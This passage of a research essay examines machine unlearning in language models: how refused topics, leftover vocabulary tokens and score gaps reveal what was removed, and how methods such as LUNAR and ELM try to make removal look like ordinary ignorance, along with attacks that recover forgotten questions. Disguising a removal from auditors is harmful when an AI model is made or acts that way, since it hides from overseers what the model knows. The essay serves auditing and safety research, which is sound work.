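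Cuthbertson (2024) reported in the Independent article *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* that by 3 December ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but the other five names still caused errors. By treating one block as a mistake and removing it, while leaving the others in place, OpenAI gave people reason to think that the others were deliberate. A company can avoid giving this hint only if it treats questions about every name alike, including names it blocked by accident. ChatGPT's response to the Independent was that the cause might be privacy concerns or incomplete data. This doesn't help identify the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation without any information about the filters around it.

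News coverage of the blocks caused some of the harm that the complaints had been about, because reporters had to repeat the false accusations against Turley and Hood to explain why ChatGPT might be blocking their names. A block can also go almost unnoticed for a long time. A Techdirt reader pointed out the one on Hood's name about a month after he threatened to sue, roughly a year and a half before the other names made news.

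### Mapping what a model refuses to discuss

Users found the blocked names by luck and guesswork. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) developed a way to search for refused subjects systematically. They start the model's reply for it so that it goes on to list sensitive subjects, then use each subject to prompt for related ones. The model then writes six requests about each subject and tries to answer them. A subject counts as refused if the model refuses at least half the time, so the search doesn't rely on the model's own account of what it refuses.

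The researchers checked the method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers had published the data that trained it to refuse 36 kinds of request. According to the paper's abstract, the search found 31 of them, but the results by category add up to 30, which matches the 83% given elsewhere. Asking the model what it wouldn't discuss found 28, with fewer prompts. Most of the kinds that both approaches missed were requests to act like a person, such as by sharing a dream.

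Asking directly worked much less well on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further for reasoning. The search found that the model refused questions on protests, human rights, Taiwan and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, nearly all of which direct questioning had missed. The original Llama answered questions on the same subjects, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training.

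DeepSeek's model still contained information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and described them in detail when the researchers wrote the first words of its reasoning. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in 96% of refusals this part was empty. Missing reasoning is still weak evidence of a forbidden subject, because the model also skipped its reasoning in many ordinary short answers and in longer ones that followed the party's official position. In a set with equal numbers of refusals and answers, only 60% of the replies without reasoning were refusals, which means about 64% of the answers lacked reasoning too.

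A model may reliably refuse a subject that its developer never meant to exclude, because it can extend its training to neighbouring subjects. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the intentional refusals would require the training data. The method also requires an interface that lets the user write the start of the model's reply. At the time of the study, Anthropic's interface allowed this, but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's did not.

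### Refusals that came back

Perplexity, a search company, trained DeepSeek's model further to remove its political refusals and released the result as R1-1776. Perplexity tested it on a fixed set of questions and found no censorship left. Rager and colleagues also found none in the full-precision model. But when they stored each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, it refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive subjects that the full-precision version discussed freely.

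Perplexity's paid service also showed similar censorship, and one of the company's engineers confirmed that the service was running the compressed version. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

This case is the closest of these to approximate unlearning, since Perplexity adjusted an existing model to remove something it had learned. It removed a tendency to refuse, so the case doesn't prove that forgotten facts would return in the same way. But it shows that a small change to the parameters can bring back behaviour that further training appeared to have removed. An observer can also learn from the returning refusals what the training was meant to remove. Someone testing only the full-precision model would have missed this, so a developer needs to test the version that customers will use.

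### Words left in the vocabulary

A model can also reveal something about text it never trained on. Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which the developer builds before training, often from a different and smaller collection of text. The usual method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. If a username appears thousands of times in that collection, it can become a single token. If the developer then leaves the pages it came from out of the training data, the token still stays in the vocabulary.

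A model that has hardly trained on a token can behave oddly when a user types it, such as by failing to repeat it or producing nonsense. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduces a way to find such tokens from a model's weights.

Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when it processes the token. In most models, training adjusts this list only when the token appears in the text. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every training step. If each step shrinks an unused embedding by 0.01%, less than 1% of its original size is left after 50,000 steps. Land and Bartolo therefore look for the tokens with the smallest embeddings.

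Some models use the same embeddings for reading and for predicting the next token. Each training step then changes all of them, so size is less informative, but tokens that are never the right prediction all move in a similar direction. For these models, the researchers take tokens that they know are unused and average their embeddings to get a vector u. They then calculate

1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

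for every other embedding e. The result is 0 if e points in exactly the same direction as u, so a low value suggests that the model has hardly trained on that token.

Land and Bartolo then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens by prompting the model to repeat each one, and confirm a token if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. They checked this shortcut on OLMo v1.7, for which they had counts of how often each token occurred in training. The embedding measures followed those counts closely. Testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the 2% shortlist.

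| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |

GPT-NeoX has the fewest under-trained tokens because its developers used the same text to build the vocabulary and train the model. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many as GPT-2 XL.

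The leftover tokens reveal something about the text used to build the vocabulary. GPT-2's include pieces of usernames, and GPT-4o's include phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements, one of them for a lottery app. For StarCoder2, a model that writes computer code, the developers published the text they used to build the vocabulary, so Land and Bartolo could trace some tokens to their source. Several Swiss German words came from a single file of solutions to a word game.

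Such tokens can suggest where a closed model came from. Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2. A leaked version of the model had already given signs that it might be based on Llama 2, and these failures supported them.

None of this shows that a developer deliberately removed anything. The mismatch usually arises because a developer borrows a vocabulary or changes the data between the two stages. Many under-trained tokens are by-products of merging. "TheNitrome", for example, is left over from building the longer token "TheNitromeFan", so it may almost never occur by itself.

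Still, the finding exposes a possible gap in exact unlearning. Suppose a developer deletes the word-game file and retrains the model from scratch but keeps the old vocabulary. The new model has never trained on the file, but its vocabulary still contains the Swiss German tokens that the file introduced. If the words occur nowhere else, their embeddings will be close to zero. An observer with only the retrained model could tell that the developer once had text containing those words and that it wasn't in the training data, but not whether anyone had asked for its deletion. To remove the file completely, the developer would have to rebuild the vocabulary as well. Approximate unlearning is less likely to leave this sign, because the original model trained on the file, so the tokens' embeddings are a normal size when unlearning begins.

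### Subjects that developers name themselves

Sometimes the developer has already disclosed the subject, which leaves little to discover. Tulu-3's training data is public, so anyone can look up what the model was trained to refuse. A developer who filters hazardous biology out of the training text can also say so in the model's documentation. Outsiders then have only finer details to infer, such as whether the filter also removed ordinary vaccine research. Testing the model on related subjects can suggest what else was removed, though a low score may instead mean that the model was never good at that subject.

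An announcement also gives outsiders a claim to test. Because Perplexity had said publicly what it was trying to remove, Rager and colleagues could show that its deployed model still refused political questions.

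## Attempts to make removal look like ignorance

A developer that hasn't announced what it removed, and would prefer nobody to notice, has to release a model that looks as if it had never learned the subject. Most unlearning research aims instead to match a retrained model, which can still leave an obvious gap in the model's knowledge.

### Two standards

An unlearned model meets the retraining standard if nobody can tell it from a model retrained without the forget set, and the ordinary-ignorance standard if nobody can tell it from a model that knows little about the subject even though no one removed anything.

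For a single record, a model that meets the first standard usually meets the second too. A hospital model retrained without one patient's notes is still an ordinary hospital model, since nearly everyone in the world is missing from its training data.

When a developer removes a whole subject, even perfect unlearning can reveal the removal. Suppose a model that has unlearned virology matches one retrained without any virology text. The retrained model has still trained on genetics, immunology and cell biology, so it might answer 80% of questions correctly in those subjects and only 30% in virology. Ordinary training data rarely produce that combination, because immunology books also discuss viruses. An observer who sees the same scores in the unlearned model will therefore suspect a removal.

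In an extreme case, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025, *LUNAR*) made three language models forget individual items of common knowledge, like who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. A developer could in principle retrain a model on text that never named the author, but nobody would believe that a model trained on plenty of English literature had missed Shakespeare by chance.

Meeting the second standard doesn't guarantee the first either. A developer could weaken a model across all of biology until it resembled one trained mostly on law and finance. The weakened model would then know far less genetics than the retrained model.

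### How uneven are ordinary models?

Natural training data leave gaps too, so how strongly a gap suggests removal depends on how often untouched models show one of the same size. This is the false alarm rate, which matters for the trace detectors as well.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on the natural rate, because it reports scores for four models before any unlearning. Like the original models in the trace experiments, these models scored higher on the WMDP questions about hazardous biology than on MMLU, but on the questions about cyberattacks they scored 14 to 19 percentage points lower than on MMLU. The objection is therefore correct for cyberattacks, and an observer who took any shortfall as a sign of removal would wrongly conclude that all four models had undergone unlearning.

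Results from four general-purpose models, two of them versions of Llama 3, can't show how uneven performance is across subjects in specialised models. But a model trained mainly on computer code would probably do badly on questions about genetics as well as virology. It is harder to explain by chance why a model would do well on every subject related to virology but fail on virology itself. The objection is therefore weakest for subjects that people normally write about together with related ones, and strongest for isolated subjects, such as a small company's contracts, which any collection of web text could easily miss.

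### Four ways of not knowing

An observer also reads what the model writes when he asks about the missing subject. The reply can take four forms.

| Reply | What it reveals | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent text | Something has damaged the model, and the damage marks out the subject | No answer, but no false belief |
| Refusal | Someone probably chose to block the subject, though the model may still know it | No answer, and often no reason |
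| Plain statement of not knowing | Little, unless the model guesses at similar questions | No answer, but she knows to look elsewhere |
| Fluent wrong answer | Little from one reply, but a test of the whole subject exposes the gap | She may believe it |

Whether a wrong answer or a statement of not knowing looks natural depends on how the same model handles other things it doesn't know. Shen and colleagues give an example from PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts between invented companies. They asked different versions of Llama2-7B when one of the contracts took effect. The retrained model, which had trained on other contracts but not that one, gave a wrong date in the right format, as did the model unlearned with NPO. The version unlearned with their own method, LUNAR, said it could not determine the date.

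LUNAR's reply is the most useful to an honest user but the least like the retrained model's. An observer could exploit this difference by also asking for the date of a made-up contract. If the model guesses a date for that one but says it doesn't know the date of the real contract, it evidently treats the real one differently.

### Redirecting questions to "I don't know"

RMU scrambles a model's reply by pushing its activations towards a random vector. Shen and colleagues instead push them towards the activations the model already produces when it declines to answer. They run the model on the forget set and on a set of reference questions that it can't or won't answer, and average the activations at one layer for each set. Subtracting the forget-set average from the reference average gives a vector r. They then retrain a single matrix in that layer so that activations for forget-set questions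 move by r, while those for retained questions stay the same.

The reference questions are either harmful requests, which the model refuses, or 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws, which it says it can't answer. The researchers choose the layer by looking for replies that resemble "I don't have access to this information" and don't call the question dangerous or unethical, because a reply that called a contract date dangerous would make the removal obvious.

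Shen and colleagues use "controllability" to mean a model's ability to say plainly that it cannot answer. They measure it by how closely a reply resembles a set of model refusals, and closer matches score higher. On PISTOL, LUNAR scored between 0.64 and 0.70 for the three models tested, while the retrained models all scored about 0.36. NPO's score was within 0.003 of the retrained model's each time. An observer could use the same measure to tell a LUNAR model from a retrained one.

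Their main score also favours departing from the retrained model. It is

100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²),

where F is the word overlap with the true answers on the forget set, R is the overlap on the retained data, and lower is better. For Llama2-7B on PISTOL, LUNAR scored 7.8 and retraining 34.1. If the retrained model answers retained questions almost perfectly, as it should, its F must be about 0.34. It has never seen the removed contracts, but it knows what such answers look like and guesses some of the words. LUNAR's F is at most 0.078, which is less overlap than a model that never trained on the contracts gets by guessing. Shen and colleagues describe their aim as imitating a retrained model that openly says it can't answer, but their own retrained models don't behave that way.

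*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* tests whether such replies reveal the removal. The attack combines names and question forms from retained questions, and uses most of its queries on the names and forms that have drawn refusals so far. It then puts the most suspicious name into every question form and keeps the questions the model refuses. The table shows averages over three models and three benchmarks. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer.

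| Method | Share of removed questions recovered | Share of listed questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 97% | 59% |
| NPO | 94% | 53% |
| LUNAR | 78% | 80% |

LUNAR exposed fewer of the removed questions, but an observer could be more confident about the ones it did expose, because the model refused fewer other questions. Hiding the answers completely didn't help. On PISTOL, NPO's replies shared no words with the true answers, but the attack still recovered 96% of the removed questions.

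The hardest case for the attack was Gemma-7B after unlearning with LUNAR on the TOFU authors. The model refused questions about the removed author much as it refused questions about other unfamiliar combinations of author and topic. The search became fully reliable only after the researchers merged 3,606 question wordings into 74 standard ones. A refusal therefore hides a removal best when the model also refuses many other questions, but those extra refusals make the model less useful.

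### Writing like a novice

Gandikota and colleagues aim for fluent replies instead. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the model's own idea of how a novice writes. It compares the probability of each next word after an introduction such as "As an expert in bioweapons" with the probability after "As a novice in bioweapons", and trains the model towards

new ∝ old × (novice / expert)^η,

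where η sets the strength. Suppose the next word is either a precise technical term or a vague everyday word, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. As an expert it would give them 0.8 and 0.2, and as a novice 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, the technical term scores 0.5 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.125 and the vague word scores 2. After rescaling, the technical term's probability is about 0.06. A second loss term keeps predictions on other subjects unchanged. Smaller models need a third term, which trains them on whole passages written in this way so that their replies stay readable.

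Gandikota and colleagues judge a method partly by "seamlessness", meaning how fluently the unlearned model writes about the removed subject. They prompt the unlearned model with WMDP questions and measure the perplexity of its replies under a different model, Llama 3.1-8B. A perplexity of 10 means that Llama's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

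| Model | Original | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.2 | not tested | 4.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 2.8 | not tested | 4.8 |

The researchers treat lower perplexity as better and conclude that ELM writes more fluently than RMU, but in this table ELM has lower perplexity only for Zephyr. Text with lower perplexity also isn't always more natural, because text that repeats one word is very easy to predict. For concealment, the target should be the perplexity of a model that never learned the subject. The original model's perplexity is a rough substitute, and ELM's differs from it by 1.6 to 4.9 points, sometimes above and sometimes below.

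Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a reply makes sense. When the researchers replaced the novice-style passages with random Wikipedia text, Zephyr's perplexity rose only from 11.0 to 13.1. But when asked about two families of virus, that version produced a refusal to discuss abortion. The full ELM version's reply stated that one family might be "alpha dominant" and then that the subject was too dangerous to pursue. A novice might write the first part, but the second part suggests why someone removed the subject. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM's text sometimes lacks coherent meaning.

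A model that writes fluently after unlearning can still score much lower on the removed subject than on others. After ELM, Qwen2.5-32B got 33% on hazardous biology and 78% on MMLU, a gap that a short test would reveal. An observer with access to the weights can also check the model's activations. In Zephyr, text on the removed subject produced unusual activations in the early layers after both ELM and RMU. These returned to normal size in the middle layers after ELM, but not after RMU. Chen and colleagues trained their trace detectors on RMU and NPO models, so their accuracy figures may not hold for ELM or LUNAR.

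The gap is also sharper with some methods than with others. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran ELM and circuit breaking, which pushes activations for forget-set text away from their original direction. For each method, they report the average result from the three best settings they found. The table shows the percentage of questions Mistral-7B answered correctly after unlearning with WMDP's biology texts.

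| Version | Hazardous biology | College biology | College medicine | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5 | 72.9 | 57.8 | 59.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 28.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| ELM | 32.3 | 46.3 | 41.0 | 50.0 |

By the usual criteria, circuit breaking did much better than ELM, since it removed more and damaged less. But it left the model scoring 42 points lower on hazardous biology than on college biology, compared with 5 points lower for the original model. After ELM the gap was 14 points, so the model looked more like one that had never learned much biology, but getting that resemblance meant losing over a third of the model's college biology. Results for ELM also vary a lot with the settings. After ELM, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 57% on hazardous biology in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and 32% in Gandikota and colleagues' experiments.

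### Leaving the subject out of training

A developer that filters a subject out before training has nothing to erase afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model used all the data and others used filtered versions.

Both filters started with a list of 6,178 terms taken from papers on topics related to biological threats, and any document containing two or more of the terms counted as suspect. The strong filter dropped every suspect document, which removed 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The weak filter dropped the same documents from the main set, but a trained classifier reviewed the suspect documents in the smaller set, and the developers dropped only 5.0% of that set. Filtering added less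 than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP's biology questions. Random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore also separated 868 questions that other models couldn't easily guess from the answer options alone.

| Training data | All questions | Hard-to-guess questions |
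|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 |

When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The researchers tested neighbouring knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with what had been removed. Strong filtering lowered the average on general benchmarks by less than one percentage point, though there could still be a larger drop in one subject. The term list used for filtering includes ordinary medical phrases such as "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", and in one test fewer than half of the documents it flagged were about the target topics. The filtered models therefore probably lack some ordinary medical knowledge too.

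This gap is harder to notice than the ones unlearning left. An observer who expected 53% and found 40% would need about 240 questions for the shortfall to reach four standard errors, compared with about ten for Qwen2.5-32B, which fell from 83% to 33% after ELM. Part of the difference arises because O'Brien and colleagues started with a model that knew less biology, so filtering a stronger model might leave a larger gap. A filtered model also has no earlier version to compare it with, unless the developer trains an unfiltered counterpart.

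Another way to tell a filtered model from one that has only suppressed its knowledge is to give it a passage containing the answer. The filtered models could then answer correctly, as a capable reader new to the subject would. Models that had undergone circuit breaking often still failed. This failure is useful for safety because it makes it harder to restore the ability by supplying the missing facts, but it also shows that the model reacts to the subject rather than merely not knowing it.

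The second test is further training. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models with circuit breaking quickly regained the biology knowledge. The filtered models still lacked it, and they also resisted 10,000 steps of training on biothreat papers much better than the other models did. Newer unlearning methods may reduce this difference. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) also removes traces of a concept from the token embeddings. After attempts to retrain Llama-3.1-8B on the removed concept, its accuracy recovered to only 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods.

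O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the removed knowledge with false knowledge. They had another model rewrite the biothreat papers with errors, which in one version were meant to be too subtle for non-experts to notice. If this had worked, the model would have given confident wrong answers. Training on the altered papers worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-related text helped the models guess, and that the papers did not form a consistent false account because they were altered one at a time.

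All of these were base models without chat training, and the researchers tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. The models' replies would probably pass for ordinary ignorance, but the scores alone don't show this. O'Brien and colleagues left open what ignorance looks like inside a network and released their models so others could study it.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether removal can pass for ignorance, researchers would have to give a detector several kinds of model without saying which is which:

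- models unlearned by various methods, including some the detector has never met
- models retrained or filtered without the same subject
- models fine-tuned for other purposes, such as politeness, medicine or another language
- untouched models, including some that are naturally weak in the subject

The detector would have to classify each model by whether a subject had been removed and, if so, which subject. The released *Deep Ignorance* models are a good starting point because they include filtered, unfiltered and circuit-broken versions of the same design. Researchers could apply RMU, NPO, ELM and LUNAR to copies of the unfiltered model, and fine-tune other copies on unrelated material.

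If the detector could distinguish the unlearned models from the filtered ones, the methods would have failed the retraining standard, and a better method might fix that. If it could also distinguish the filtered models from the untouched ones, the gap itself would be detectable, and no unlearning method that only matched retraining could hide it. If it flagged models fine-tuned on medicine, it would be detecting change in general.

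The experiment would need many models, because even a thousand replies from one model are weak evidence of how other models behave. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of models, researchers would have to test about 300 models with no removal and see no false alarm, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Filtered models are much more expensive to make than fine-tuned ones. The computing contract for all the training runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000. A practical version would therefore use a few filtered models and several hundred fine-tuned ones.

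### Whether anyone should hide a removal

Researchers who study how to detect unlearning mostly treat detectable removal as a weakness, because it can help attackers recover dangerous knowledge and can expose people who asked for their data to be deleted.

Others have reasons to want removal to be visible. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider audit procedures with different levels of access to a model essential to unlearning. They also point out that the law assumes data are either deleted or not, while existing tests can give only probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues worry, as do Peleg and colleagues, that someone could use unlearning to remove legitimate knowledge without users noticing. This would be harder to catch if the removal were better disguised.

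Treating absence and deletion as separate claims removes some of the conflict. A person who asks for erasure mainly wants to know that the model no longer reflects her record. A membership test on the final model gives some evidence of that, and differential privacy gives a guarantee, even if the model shows no sign of a deletion. But after perfect unlearning, the final model looks the same whether her record was deleted or never used, so no test of that model can prove that a deletion took place. To verify the deletion, an auditor would need the original model, the forget set and the training records. The developer can share these with the auditor in confidence and tell the person privately that it has complied, without leaving a sign for everyone else.

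Subjects are harder to keep secret, and hiding them brings less benefit. A developer can name a broad subject and withhold the details, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they published their models and filtering code but not the documents they had filtered out. An attacker who learns that a model has truly lost a subject still has to find good training material and teach it again, or supply the facts himself. This discovery helps him more if the knowledge is still there and easy to restore. Secrecy therefore protects a shallow removal more than a thorough one, and shallow removals are also the kind that outside auditors most need to find. Barez and colleagues add that a model may be able to rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it kept, and hiding the gap does not prevent this.

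The case for hiding a removal is much stronger when the data is about a person, because a visible deletion can reveal something private about them even when no trace of their record remains.
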